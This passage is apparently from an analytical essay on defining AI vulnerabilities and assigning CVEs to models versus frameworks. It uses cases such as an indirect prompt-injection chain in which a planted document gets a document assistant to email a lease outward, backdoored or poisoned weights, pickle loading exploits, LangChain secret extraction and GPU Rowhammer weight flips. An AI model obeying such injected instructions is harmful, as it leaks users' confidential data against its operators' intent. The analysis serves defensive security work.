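1. A stranger uploads a document that looks like a schedule to the warehouse lease and includes an instruction to email the full lease to an outside address. The stranger can add to the index but cannot read or delete anything in it.
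2. An employee asks about the lease. The index retrieves the false schedule, and the glue code joins it to the question. The stranger has now added text to the model's input without seeing the rest of it.
3. The model follows the instruction and writes a request to the email tool. The stranger has influenced the output, though only indirectly, since the model might have ignored the instruction.
4. The email tool sends the lease to the stranger.

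The first step exploits a pipeline-level flaw, and the third exploits something the model has learned. A login check would close this route, though a hostile letter could still enter the index in the ordinary way. Restricting the email tool would stop the last step however the text got in. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues note that defenders need not fix an attack chain at its first step. For instance, if someone has planted a backdoor in a self-driving car's vision model, the carmaker might check the model's output against lidar readings instead of paying to retrain the model.

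The paper's account of backdoors contains another such chain. An attacker can plant a backdoor by compromising the data augmentation library, which makes altered copies of the training examples just before the model trains on them. The model then learns the backdoor even though the stored dataset is clean. Developers seldom save or review the altered copies, because storing them would be very expensive, so the attacker doesn't even need to make the changes subtle.

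An attack chain can also run from the model to the software. In the paper's example, an attacker publishes a malicious package on a public registry under the same name as a company's private package. The attacker then prompts a coding assistant to use the package, and the assistant adds it by name without specifying the private registry. The build tool downloads the malicious version and runs it.

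The method lets specialists divide the work. A hardware engineer who finds that a fault lets an attacker briefly alter a running model's weights can report just that, and colleagues who know about attacks on AI can work out the consequences. However, the paper supports the method with worked examples and doesn't test whether it finds more problems than other methods. Its study of a company document system much like the firm's treats the database and source documents as well protected, and identifies the filter that guards the language model as something clever prompts might get past. An analysis of the whole system can therefore still end up focusing on manipulation of the model.

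Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues also name "conventional" and "AI-based" vulnerabilities separately, although they count both as vulnerabilities that come with adding AI to a product. Defenders who follow their method must consider the two together but don't need a single term for them.

### How security frameworks include the supply chain

Several widely used frameworks already list ordinary software problems alongside attacks on models. MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue from the US research organisation MITRE, arranges techniques for attacking AI systems by stage, from reconnaissance to final impact, and includes supply-chain compromise among them. This technique appears as "ML Supply Chain Compromise" in a Japanese translation of an older OWASP entry, *LLM05*.

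OWASP's 2026 list ranks supply chain fourth, after prompt injection, the disclosure of sensitive information and excessive agency, which means giving an AI system more power to act than is safe. A vote by practitioners counted for three-quarters of the ranking, and data from public vulnerability databases for one-quarter. According to Invicti, the supply-chain entry includes "artifact-trust failure", which presumably means trusting a model file or similar component without checking it. The previous edition's entry, OWASP's *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain*, explained that the risks in machine learning extend beyond code flaws and dependencies to models and data from third parties. It still covered the older risks, and its first example, as given in the Japanese translation *LLM03:2025 サプライチェーン (Supply Chain)*, was an outdated software package.

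The Coalition for Secure AI divides the supply chain into data, models, applications and infrastructure, and matches threats with controls. It recommends protecting weights from tampering by restricting access to stored models and signing them cryptographically, so that users can detect changes. It also wants two people to review any change to the code that defines a model's architecture. Its analysis covers unmaintained libraries and compromised outside services as well. The coalition thought that ATLAS and similar frameworks from Google and Microsoft focused too much on models already in use, and too little on where a model came from and whether anyone had altered it.

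These documents show that practitioners find it useful to put both kinds of problem on one checklist. They are weaker evidence of what "AI vulnerability" means, because OWASP lists risks and the coalition lists threats. OWASP includes misinformation, which can do harm without an attacker. The coalition includes two problems that few security teams would call vulnerabilities: fine-tuning a model on irrelevant data, which mainly wastes effort and makes the model less accurate, and training on copyrighted material, which mainly causes legal trouble.

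### When the term covers too much

The broad definition depends heavily on what "endangers" means. An SQL injection flaw in an AI company's payroll system might let an intruder steal an administrator's password, use it to reach the training servers and alter a model. With enough steps, almost any flaw on the company's network endangers its models. If all of these flaws count, "AI vulnerability" means little more than "vulnerability at a company that uses AI", and the term wouldn't help defenders decide where to look.

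Supporters can reply that a familiar bug may pose a risk that people don't expect when it occurs in an AI system. Python's pickle format, for example, can run code when a program loads a file, and the coalition advises organisations to ban it in favour of safer formats. Someone who would never run a stranger's program might still download a model from one, thinking of it as data.

The coalition points out that the libraries in an AI application can often access the model's inputs and outputs, so a compromised library in the document assistant could read contracts and change answers. It says machine-learning practitioners can't reasonably be expected to track every indirect dependency of their frameworks, and recommends automated inventories instead. Known flaws in these dependencies can go unfixed for a long time because an update may break something else.

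The damage can also outlast the flaw. The translated OWASP entry warns that an outdated package is riskier when developers use it to build or fine-tune a model. If an attacker exploits a training library to plant a backdoor, updating the library does not remove the backdoor from the model's weights. After most intrusions, a company can replace altered files with clean copies, but a clean copy of a newly trained model may never have existed.

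These are good reasons to take ordinary flaws in AI systems seriously, but context changes the risk of any bug. A web server flaw matters more at a hospital than on a hobby site, yet people don't call it a medical vulnerability. The reply is more useful for limiting the broad definition, which could include an ordinary flaw only if the AI changes what an attacker can do with it or what the defender must do afterwards. The flaw in the training library would then count, but the one in the payroll system normally would not. The LiteLLM hijack would be borderline because the theft needed nothing specific to AI, but the keys to AI services probably made the library a more attractive target.

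Applying this limit requires knowing how people use the software. Someone who finds a bug in an image-decoding library can tell its maintainers which versions it affects and what kind of file triggers it, but usually doesn't know whether a particular user is decoding holiday photographs or training data.

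## The case for assigning flaws to software and seldom to models

The person who finds the bug in the image-decoding library can file a useful report without anyone having to decide whether it is an AI vulnerability. The component rule builds on this by having people record a flaw against the software component where someone can fix it. Nobody can fix a model's weights by correcting a few faulty lines, so very few flaws would be recorded against models.

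NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, from September 2025, is probably the most direct statement of the rule. NVIDIA mainly sells chips, but it also publishes models and makes frameworks, the software that loads and runs them, so it has a stake in where CVEs are assigned. Bugs in its frameworks already get CVE identifiers, so the rule changes nothing for them, and it would spare the company from filing records against its models. That stake doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to check it carefully.

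### NVIDIA's verdict on each kind of attack

NVIDIA sorts proposals for model CVEs into three groups. Some describe a flaw in the application or framework around the model, such as careless handling of user sessions. Others describe supply-chain problems, such as altered weights or a compromised repository, which NVIDIA would track through supply-chain security rather than CVEs. The CVE Program, however, lets CNAs treat a maliciously modified product as vulnerable, as GitHub did for Trivy. The remaining proposals describe statistical behaviour, such as bias or a tendency to memorise training data. NVIDIA thinks that this behaviour falls outside the CVE definition and that application designers have to allow for it.

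It then offers two questions for deciding whether a CVE should apply to a model:

- Did the model fail at its intended function, inference (turning inputs into outputs), in a way that breaches security?
- Is the problem specific to this model, so that an identifier would help users find and fix it?

NVIDIA thinks a model should almost never get its own CVE record. Anyone with unrestricted access to a model can try the known types of attack on it, so a record would only repeat that models in general are vulnerable to those attacks.

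In an extraction attack, for example, someone copies a model's behaviour or works out some of its weights by sending it many queries. NVIDIA blames applications that allow unlimited queries or return too much detail, such as logits, the raw scores a model gives each possible next token. The operator can limit queries and return only text without changing the model.

The verdict on leaks of training data is similar but harder to accept. In membership inference, an attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data, and in data reconstruction, they get the model to reproduce memorised examples. NVIDIA wants people to apply defences such as differential privacy and query monitoring "at the system level". Query monitoring can be applied there, but developers usually apply differential privacy during training, adding noise to limit how much the model can learn from any one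 record. Protecting a finished model this way normally means retraining it, which changes the weights.

NVIDIA counts both altered pictures and jailbreaks (prompts that get a language model to break its restrictions) as adversarial inputs. It says that in both cases the model applies its parameters as trained, and that the application has failed to detect or limit hostile queries.

The component rule is most convincing for malicious code that runs when a program loads a model file. The code relies on an unsafe file format or a flaw in the framework. Switching to a safe format or another framework removes the risk without changing anything the model has learned, so any CVE belongs to the framework. NVIDIA's red team has repeatedly found a related flaw in applications that directly run code written by a language model. A hostile prompt may get the model to write harmful code, but the programmers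 decide whether the application runs it.

Poisoning is the one exception. If an attacker planted a backdoor during training, the poisoned weights are a distinct object that people can track, and others can reproduce the bad behaviour. NVIDIA accepts that such models "may warrant CVE-level tracking", but thinks checking where data and models came from will often work better.

### What the CVE Program has decided so far

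The CVE Program had been working on the question for more than a year when NVIDIA's article appeared. According to its *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2024), board members proposed a temporary group on AI that June. By August the group was meeting regularly. A board member then asked whether the board had ever voted to create it, and the board asked for a charter to vote on.

The group's questions in the CVE Program's notes from August were basic. It asked whether poor answers from an AI product could be a vulnerability, and about a product trained on medical conditions that gives bad results when an organisation uses it for business. It also asked how to record versions of AI services that change daily or more often. But it considered a flaw in an AI tool straightforward, because the program already knew how to handle vulnerabilities in tools.

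In December the group prepared a survey on what should be "CVE-able". In the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2024), a board member called for clear limits soon, because outside organisations might otherwise shape the scope of AI-related CVEs and make it inconsistent. The results came the next month, and the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2025) describe them as "surprisingly mixed", without giving figures or identifying which cases divided people. The program drafted these notes with Microsoft's Copilot before people reviewed them, so the word "surprisingly" may not deserve much weight. The disagreement is more informative, because the survey asked about specific cases and the respondents presumably knew the CVE rules well.

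The group also worked on definitions that would distinguish models from systems, architectures and parameters. Keller gives a second-hand account of one of its early conclusions in *No CVE, no problem*, a post for the security company Zafran. A prompt injection that merely gets past a filter meant to detect it generally shouldn't receive a CVE, but one that produces a familiar security failure, such as exposing personal data, can. In the document assistant, a letter that only gets past a filter would not receive a CVE, while a letter that gets the assistant to send leases to a stranger might.

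By spring 2025 the group had a draft "AI Playbook". The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) for 1 October describe it as guidance for organisations that release products containing AI. It covered bugs in loading model files as well as prompt injection, and aimed to clarify when such problems should get a CVE. The group emphasised that most problems come from the applications that use models rather than from the models.

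This supports NVIDIA's position, but the minutes give no count or list of cases. RAND also gave no figures for its similar claim about glue code. There may be a selection effect too, because the CVE Program registers flaws in products, and people who find odd behaviour in a model may never report it there.

A talk at VulnCon 2025, a conference on vulnerability management, made much the same argument. An online summary credits it to O'Lincoln (2025), in *Models and Systems*. "O'Lincoln" may be a garbled version of Erick Galinkin's name, since NVIDIA lists its article among his posts. If so, the talk is not independent support for the article's argument.

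It is unclear whether the program published the playbook. In October 2025 the board was still discussing whether to release it as a white paper or a blog post. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) for 21 January do not mention it, and neither do the notes of a public forum that the CVE Program (2026) held in July. That forum was about using AI to find flaws in software, so the omission is only weak evidence that the playbook was not published. The draft therefore shows the position the working group was leaning toward, but it can't be cited as settled policy.

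The group's other proposal may matter more for the definition of an AI vulnerability. According to the CVE Program's minutes for May 2025, the group wanted to add tags identifying AI-related records. A record for a flaw in a model server could then name the server, as the component rule requires, and carry an AI tag for people who defend AI systems. That would remove one practical reason for arguing about the term, although someone would still have to decide which records to tag.

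### The comparison with SQL injection

NVIDIA supports its rule with a comparison to blind SQL injection. In this attack, a website lets a stranger add commands to a database query but doesn't display the results. The attacker asks yes-or-no questions and infers the answers from how the site responds, which might be to load the page normally for yes and show an error for no. If a secret code uses 128 possible characters, seven questions are enough to identify each character, because $2^7 = 128$, and an eight-character code takes 56. The database answers all the questions correctly, and the flaw is in the website that let the attacker send them.

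The comparison works well for extraction, where an attacker also sends many queries that the model answers as intended and gradually pieces together a secret. It works less well for prompt injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C calls it dangerous to compare prompt injection to SQL injection. He was writing for security professionals in general and does not mention NVIDIA, but his objection applies to the company's argument.

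Programmers can fix the cause of SQL injection by using a parameterised query, which gives the database a command with a blank in it and supplies the user's text separately. The database then treats the text as a value, whatever it contains. If someone types a command to delete every lease into the search box, the database only looks for a lease with that text as its name.

A language model has no separate slot for data. Developers can label some text as data, but David C regards this as imposing a distinction between data and instructions on a technology that does not have one. He thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix. He compares the model to a "confused deputy", a program with special permissions that an attacker tricks into using them on the attacker's behalf. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable".

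An application cannot reliably detect hostile queries because, as David C notes, an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways to get past a filter. This weakens part of NVIDIA's argument that the application should detect or limit such queries. It seems unfair to call an application defective for missing one when no programmer knows how to make it catch every one.

Limiting what a hostile instruction can achieve is much more realistic, and David C's view here is close to NVIDIA's. He describes prompt injection as a class of *application* vulnerability, in which developers join their own instructions to untrusted text and then trust the response as if the two had been kept separate. He recommends safeguards outside the model that restrict what the system can do. He also likes a rule from an online discussion that when a model reads text from someone, its permissions should drop to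 that person's. Under this rule, the document assistant would lose access to the firm's other leases and email account while it was reading a landlord's letter.

The two therefore disagree much more about how complete a repair can be than about where to make it. The SQL comparison is misleading if it suggests that careful programmers can eliminate prompt injection, but the component rule still applies as long as the application's developers can prevent a particular harm.

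Changes to the surrounding software sometimes can't prevent a model's error. For example, restricting an assistant's permissions will not stop it from leaving a penalty clause out of a summary. For such cases, David C advises that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model. That is sensible advice to a deployer, but it doesn't identify a software component that anyone can fix.

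### Whether "it works as designed" excuses too much

Working as designed is not a complete defence, though NVIDIA often defends models on that ground. A model server that its supplier shipped without a password may be working as designed when it accepts requests from anyone on the internet, but the CVE Program tells CNAs that they should normally count such insecure defaults as vulnerabilities.

NVIDIA's best reply is that it uses the phrase to locate a flaw, not to deny that one exists. In its SQL example, the database works as designed, so the flaw must be in the website. By the same reasoning, a CVE belongs with an open model server, because controlling access is part of the server's job, not the model's, and the model has no way to do it.

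The reply deals with insecure defaults, but it depends on how people describe a model's job. NVIDIA describes it as inference, so a model does its job whenever it applies its parameters to an input. Every set of weights does this, including weights that contain a backdoor. NVIDIA therefore can't base its own exception on whether the model failed at inference.

The developer of a chat model would probably describe the model's job differently. Developers put a lot of work into training these models to follow the operator's instructions and refuse dangerous requests, and they advertise the results. By that description, a model that obeys a hostile letter has failed at something its developer intended it to do.

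There is a good reason to want a narrower description, though. If every unwanted answer counted as a failure, the register would have to consider bad summaries and medical models that people use for business, which were among the cases that puzzled the working group in 2024. NVIDIA's test excludes these, but its requirement of a security breach would exclude most of them on its own. So a test could count failures to follow the operator's instructions and still leave out ordinary mistakes.

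The CVE Program gives some weight to intended use. In its pilot rules, it tells participants not to assign an identifier when untrusted input could reach a flaw only in an installation that is unsupported or has little relevance to real-world security. A supplier can therefore argue that nobody should use its product in a certain way. That defence is weaker for language models, because one of the main reasons people buy them is to read letters, web pages and other untrusted text.

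### Identifiers for flaws that nobody can patch

NVIDIA also argues that CVEs exist to track discrete, fixable weaknesses, so an identifier for a flaw without a patch adds noise. But the program's definition of a vulnerability requires a flaw to be exploitable and does not mention a fix. At the CVE Program's forum in July 2026, Jerry Gamblin of the security company Empirical Security described CVE as a naming system. A name can be useful before a patch exists. Keller similarly argues that without shared identifiers, AI findings end up scattered across blogs and advisories, and security teams struggle to tell whether two reports describe the same problem.

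Users can also respond to a flaw that has no patch. A firm that learned of a serious weakness in the model behind its AI assistant could disconnect the email tool or switch to a different model.

The CVE Program already accepts some records that give users nothing to install. Google and Microsoft publish "no action" CVEs for vulnerabilities in their cloud services, which the program's board discussed in December 2024. These are only a partial precedent for model flaws, because cloud users have nothing to do, presumably because the provider makes the repair, whereas a model's general weakness to prompt injection may be impossible to repair.

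NVIDIA's strongest reply is that listing attacks separately for each model would create too many records. If a register did this for five familiar attacks and 10,000 models, it would gain 50,000 records with nearly the same advice in each. Some participants in the July forum said reports had already increased tenfold or more as AI tools made flaws easier to find, and a summary of their comments identified checking and sorting the reports as the main bottleneck. Adding thousands of records that nobody could act on would make this worse.

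This is a convincing argument against recording a general weakness again for each model. It is less convincing against recording particular flaws, and it doesn't show that general weaknesses should go unrecorded. Prompt injection in general could have one entry in the CWE list, which fits the approach Sinha and colleagues recommend.

Others want to extend the present system or build something alongside it. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* places both poisoning and adversarial inputs outside the scope of CVE and concludes that the industry needs better ways to share information about such attacks. NVIDIA, by contrast, allows that deliberately backdoored models might qualify for CVEs. AI Village's *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration* describes what its author sees as the smallest set of changes needed to reuse the CVE process for machine learning. The author acknowledges that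 the adapted process is mostly untested, though organisers tried parts of it at a public red-teaming event. NVIDIA could accept either approach, since its argument is about where CVEs belong, but it would have to concede that a flaw without a CVE can still deserve a public record.

### A flaw in one version of a model

Some model flaws may be specific enough to meet NVIDIA's requirement that users be able to identify and fix the problem. For example, researchers might discover that one odd string of characters makes version 2 of an open-weight model ignore the operator's instructions nearly every time, but has no effect on version 1 or on other developers' models. If the developer soon released a version 3 without the flaw, a CVE record would be useful because firms could check whether they were running version 2 and replace it, as they would replace a faulty library.

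NVIDIA makes an exception for backdoored models because their weights are a distinct object with behaviour that others can reproduce, and the same is true of version 2. NVIDIA might answer that version 2 still performed inference as trained, but so does a backdoored model. The difference is that somebody planted the backdoor on purpose. Intent is not part of the CVE definition, however, and a firm that finds a strange trigger may be unable to tell whether an attacker planted it or it arose by accident in training.

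A better reply is that such clear-cut cases are probably rare. Attacks on one model often work on others, as Goodfellow and colleagues found with altered images, so the string might affect many models. A slightly different string might also work against version 3. The developer can usually show only that the attack failed in tests, so a record listing version 3 as fixed could give users false confidence.

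The working group noticed in 2024 that versions are also hard to record for hosted services. If the developer changes a model daily, a user may not know which version answered yesterday's question. This is much less of a problem for downloaded weights, because a published file stays the same and anyone can compare its checksum with the one in a record. *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024) proposes a separate "AI-CVE" identifier whose record would give the model's type and version, the root cause and the affected products. The root cause could be an inherent flaw in the model or a problem with its data, so the proposal, unlike NVIDIA's exception, would also cover flaws that nobody planted.

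## Whether model flaws and pipeline flaws can be told apart

A record that gives a flaw's root cause is useful only if someone can tell whether the cause is in the model or in what surrounds it. Applying the narrow definition also requires a reliable way to tell. Under the broad definition, confusing the two kinds wouldn't change whether a flaw counts as a vulnerability. Under the component rule, someone has to name the component to repair, but can often do so without settling what kind of flaw it has.

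The definitions of the two kinds of flaw suggest a test, which is to imagine moving the document assistant's weights, unchanged, to new software and hardware that have no flaws. If the problem remains after the move, it was in the model, and if it disappears, it was in the pipeline. This relocation test gives a quick answer in some cases and a confusing one in others.

### A model file that runs code when loaded

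Before the assistant can answer, its loading library has to turn a file into a working model. Many model files use pickle, Python's standard format for saving objects. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that a pickle file is a small program, a sequence of instructions that an interpreter built into Python runs to rebuild the saved object. Some instructions create a number or a list. Others import a function by name and call it with arguments from the file.

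A model file can name functions to call because an object may need a particular function to rebuild it, such as one that reads weights and arranges them in the right shape. But the interpreter doesn't check whether the function has anything to do with models, so an attacker can name one that runs operating-system commands. The commands run while the file is loading, before anyone has asked the model a question. People have publicly warned about this since 2011.

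PyTorch, the main library for building and running neural networks, has a weights-only option that is meant to stop model files from running malicious code when they load. The option limits the pickle interpreter to a short list of approved functions, and a file that calls for anything else fails to load. PyTorch introduced the option in version 1.13 and made it the default in version 2.6. The option also blocks some harmless models. Of the 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories that Kellas and colleagues examined, 15.4% had at least one model that needed a function outside the list. Some library maintainers switch the option off so that their users' models will load.

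In April 2025, PyTorch's maintainers disclosed that the option could fail even when it was on. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry on the site of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw critical. It affected version 2.5.1 and earlier, and version 2.6.0 fixed it. According to OSV's advisory (2025), PyTorch's documentation had described loading with the option as safe, so careful users were relying on it.

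Two accounts describe how the attack got around the restriction. InfoconDB's *Safe Harbor or Hostile Waters*, the summary of a conference talk by the people who found the flaw, says that the loading function still accepted TorchScript files when the option was on. TorchScript is a PyTorch format that stores a model's program along with its weights. A commenter on the bug tracker of the software company Red Hat (2025) blames an old file format based on tar archives, which the function still loaded unsafely. The accounts may describe parts of the same route or two different routes. In both, PyTorch had restricted one way of loading a file but left another open.

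A different flaw followed in January 2026. According to OSV's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026), the restricted interpreter did not properly check some instructions and storage details, so a crafted file could corrupt the computer's memory and perhaps run code that way. A list of approved functions offers little protection if the program enforcing it has a bug.

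The safetensors format removes the need for such a list. Hugging Face, which runs the largest model hub, released it in 2022. A safetensors file has a short header that describes the arrays of numbers, followed by the numbers. The format has no instruction for calling a function, so the loader has nothing to run. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) notes that the danger can arise in any format that mixes data with executable logic, not just pickle.

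If someone copies the weights from a malicious pickle file into a safetensors file, the hidden code is left behind and the model gives the same answers, so the relocation test places the flaw in the pipeline. The defence that Kellas and colleagues built supports this, because it stops malicious models without examining what they have learned. Their tool reads a library's source code to work out which functions its genuine models need, then blocks all others during loading. In their tests, it stopped all 84 malicious models and loaded 79.8% of the 252 harmless ones.

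It is harder to say when the behaviour counts as a vulnerability. If a user turns the weights-only option off, a pickle file that runs code is a documented risk. CVE-2025-32434 was a vulnerability because a pickle file could run code even with the option on, when users had good reason to believe they were safe.

Model hubs also disagree about what they are distributing. According to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025), Hugging Face treats models as executable code and scans uploads for malware, whereas PyTorch Hub runs Python code from a model's repository and leaves the user to judge whether it is safe. Someone who thinks of the whole download as "the model" might blame the model for an attack, even though the weights may be sound and the narrow definition covers only what they encode.

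### Backdoored weights in a sound pipeline

Suppose the firm now accepts only safetensors files. It downloads a model that the publisher trained to say a lease has no penalty clause whenever the lease contains a certain phrase. The hub delivers exactly the file that the publisher uploaded, the loading library is up to date, and nobody breaks into any system. A landlord who knows the phrase puts it in a lease, and the assistant gives an employee a false summary.

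If the firm moves these weights to a different server or cloud company, the backdoor goes with them, so it is a model-level flaw. Safetensors doesn't help, because the format stores the backdoored weights unchanged. A cryptographic signature on the file would be genuine, but it would not show what the model had learned.

That weakens NVIDIA's suggestion that checking where models and data came from will often work better against poisoning than a CVE record. The suggestion is plausible when an attacker has swapped a file on a hub or slipped documents past an honest developer who keeps good records. It is much less plausible when the publisher is the attacker, because the checks would correctly trace the model to the person who planted the backdoor.

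The firm's pipeline is sound, but the publisher's may not be. If the publisher was honest, someone may have broken into its training system and planted the backdoor there. The publisher would then be looking for a pipeline-level flaw while the firm had a model-level one, and both classifications would be correct. A record can avoid this confusion by listing the defect's present location separately from its origin. The firm can then see from the location that it needs different weights, and the publisher can use the origin to decide what else to inspect.

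The CVE Program's rules complicate NVIDIA's exception for backdoored weights, because the rules cover products that someone has *modified* to become malicious. They would seem to cover a good model that an attacker later poisoned. But they exclude ordinary malware, and a model that its publisher designed to be malicious from the start has more in common with that, even though it would be just as dangerous to a firm that used it.

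### Model output that a framework handles unsafely

The firm might build its assistant with LangChain, a framework for connecting language models to documents and tools. A flaw disclosed in December 2025 let attackers use hostile text to extract secrets that the model could not see. The project's GitHub advisory, *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction in dumps/loads APIs* (2025), describes the cause.

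LangChain often saves messages and loads them again, for example to keep a chat history. It marks its own saved objects with a reserved label so that the loading code rebuilds them instead of treating them as plain data. If ordinary data contained that label, the saving code should have escaped it, which means wrapping it so that the loader treats it as plain data. The saving code didn't do this, so an attacker's data could be loaded as a LangChain object.

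In the document assistant, the attack might begin with a letter that steers the model into producing data with the reserved label in one of the extra fields that accompany its answer. When the framework saves the answer and loads it again, the loader treats the data as a LangChain object that stands for a secret. It fills in the value from the machine's environment variables, where programmers often keep passwords and API keys. Before the fix, the loader did this by default.

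The attacker still has to get the secret out. Cyata (2025), the company whose researcher found the flaw, explains that an attacker could do this without ever seeing the assistant's answers. LangChain allowed one type of object that contacted a network address as soon as the framework created it, and the attacker could choose the address and attach a secret to the request. Cyata also looked for a way to run arbitrary code, but found one only for applications that later rendered a certain kind of template. Cyata sells security products for AI agents, so it has an interest in making such flaws sound alarming, but INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025) also rates this one critical.

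The relocation test places one flaw in the model and another in the framework. If the firm moves its weights to a repaired version of LangChain, the secrets are safe from this attack, but the model still follows instructions in letters. If the firm keeps the old framework and finds a model that never follows such instructions, the framework still wrongly treats data as objects. GitHub's advisory lists twelve ways an application could be exposed. The most common, according to the advisory, is through fields in a model's response, but some of the others, such as loading untrusted documents into a search store, don't require a model to do anything wrong.

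This attack therefore uses two flaws, and either can exist without the other. The model's part may not always be a flaw. If a malicious employee asked the assistant to produce data containing the label, a model that complied would be following its user's instructions. Trusting the output would be just as much a flaw in the framework. Cyata advises treating all language model output as untrusted input, which would protect an application in both situations.

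The component rule handles this case well. The maintainers added the missing escape in versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5, stopped the loader from reading secrets from environment variables by default, and limited which objects it would rebuild. None of these fixes required changing a model. Cyata's researcher remarked that the bug was an absence of code, which made it hard to spot, but once he had found it, the maintainers knew exactly where to add the missing step.

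However, a defender can't learn from a bare CVE entry how an attack arrives. INCIBE accurately gives the LangChain and PyTorch flaws the same weakness type, "Deserialization of Untrusted Data", but the PyTorch attack arrives in a model file, while the LangChain attack can arrive in a sentence. A team that read only the weakness type might check where its saved files come from and not test the assistant with hostile letters.

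### A memory fault that changes the weights

While the assistant is running, its weights are in the GPU's memory, where each bit is a small electric charge. The charges leak, so the memory refreshes them many times a second. If a program reads one row of memory often enough between refreshes, it can disturb the charge in nearby rows and change a 0 to a 1 or the reverse. This is called Rowhammer, and researchers had mostly studied it in CPU memory.

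Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, carried out a Rowhammer attack on an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation GPU that cloud companies also rent out. They tested four of its memory banks, which took about 30 hours per bank, and found eight bits they could flip. The easiest to flip needed about 12,300 activations of a single row within one refresh period. The same activation patterns produced no flips on an A100 or an RTX 3080.

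Eight bits is a tiny fraction of the card's 48 gigabytes, but a single one can be enough. The models in the experiment stored each weight in 16 bits, in a format that works like scientific notation:

$$w = (-1)^s \times 2^{\,e-15} \times \left(1 + \frac{m}{1024}\right)$$

One bit gives the sign $s$, five give the exponent $e$, and ten give the fraction $m$. For a weight of 0.1, the exponent is 11, or 01011 in binary, and the final bracket is about 1.6. If the first bit of the exponent changes from 0 to 1, the exponent becomes 27. The weight is then $2^{12} \times 1.6$, or about 6,550, which is 65,536 times too large. A number that large can make everything else the layer adds up negligible.

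The researchers tried four of the flips on five well-known image classifiers. They tested each flip on each classifier 50 times, moving the model in memory each time so that the flip hit a different weight, and reported the worst result. Two of the flips landed on the first bit of the exponent. One reduced ResNet50's accuracy from 80.26% to 0.08%, and the other reduced it to 0.02%. Random guessing among the 1,000 categories would score about 0.1%. The other two flips landed in the fraction, where they could change a weight by only a few per cent, and ResNet50's accuracy fell no lower than 80.24%.

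The reported damage is from the worst of 50 attempts, but with one of the harmful flips, eight attempts were enough to reduce accuracy across the five models by more than 99% of its original value. A greater limitation is that the attacker must run programs on the same GPU as the victim and steer the victim's weights into a weak spot in memory. The experiment also used only image classifiers, so it doesn't show what one flip would do to the model in a document assistant.

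The researchers assumed that error-correcting code (ECC) was off. ECC stores extra bits so that the hardware can detect and repair a single bit flip. On the A6000 it is optional and off by default. The researchers found that it slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%, but considered it an effective defence, and NVIDIA recommends it. But *GPUThor* (2026) reports up to 23,500 times as many flips as earlier GPU attacks achieved, and concludes that ECC is not a secure defence for GPUs.

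The result of the relocation test here depends on which copy of the weights the firm moves. If it loads the original file on another machine, the model works normally, so the defect must have been in the first machine's memory. If it saves the altered weights from memory and moves those, the damage goes with them. That would look like a model-level flaw, but the model never learned it, so a corrupted number falls somewhere between the two categories.

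It probably makes most sense to classify the flaw by its cause and describe the damaged weights as an effect. The memory was faulty before the attacker touched the model, and it would be faulty whatever the GPU was running. *GPUThor* mentions later attacks that used flips in GPU memory to gain control of the whole system, which has nothing to do with machine learning. The AI still affects how much harm a flip can do, because one flipped bit would probably go unnoticed in a photograph but can make a classifier useless. This hardware flaw would therefore count as an AI vulnerability under the broad definition, even with the limit suggested earlier, that the AI must change what an attacker can do.

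The component rule has to be extended slightly, because it is about software and this fault is in a chip. A record could name the GPU instead. Software can also make the attack harder, for instance if the GPU's driver places data in memory less predictably, but it doesn't fix the fault in the memory.

### An open server in front of a sound model

The last case takes very little skill to exploit. The firm's inference server is reachable from the internet and requires no password. The model answers every question correctly while a stranger copies its weights and reads the log of employees' conversations.

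Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Securing the AI Agent*, a report on a testing tool from the Chinese technology company Tencent, that such an exposure can let a stranger use the firm's expensive GPUs, steal or poison its models and, with some tools for building AI workflows, run code on the machine. They describe these risks as mundane in how they work but severe in their results. They discuss exposures in general and don't describe a particular victim.

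The firm's loss depends on what is on the server. Its assistant uses an open-weight model, so the stranger could have downloaded the same weights from the hub. If the firm had trained the model further on its own contracts, the weights would be worth stealing, because they might reveal some of the contracts' contents. The conversations are sensitive in either case, since they contain employees' questions and passages from the firm's letters.

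Moving the weights to a properly secured server ends the exposure, so this is clearly a pipeline problem. Whether it is also a *vulnerability* depends on who left the server open, and it is not easy to distinguish a flawed product from a careless user.

Under the narrow definition, this is an ordinary data leak, which seems right for the stolen conversations. The classification is less clear if the stranger takes private weights, because the firm could secure the server the next day and still face adversarial inputs designed using the copy.

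### The proof each flaw requires

Yang and colleagues give a different reason for keeping the layers of an AI system apart. They argue that each layer needs different evidence to show that a flaw exists. In infrastructure, a recognisable sign is enough, such as a vulnerable version number or a settings file that anyone can open. For an assistant's tools, someone has to read the code or the tool's description and work out what it does. To find out whether an assistant will reveal its confidential instructions, a tester has to talk to it. One conversation proves little about a model's resistance to jailbreaks, so testers try many attacks and report the success rate.

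From this they conclude that a test is valid only if it can produce the kind of evidence that the flaw requires. Scanning the firm's servers for old software versions will never show whether the assistant obeys instructions in letters, and a jailbreak test won't reveal an open server.

A clean result also rules out a pipeline flaw more firmly than a model flaw. If the firm runs a version of LangChain with the fix, it can be fairly confident that CVE-2025-68664 is gone. But a hostile letter might still fool the assistant even after 300 others have failed. If each letter had a 1% chance of success, independently of the others, the chance that all 300 would fail is $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. An attacker can also write a letter that resembles none of the 300.

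Establishing a hardware flaw can also take repeated trials, so the need for them at the model layer is weak support for the narrow definition. In one experiment, GPUHammer hammered each arrangement of memory rows 50 times and counted how often a known weak bit flipped. Chips also vary, so a GPU's name doesn't prove that a particular card is vulnerable.
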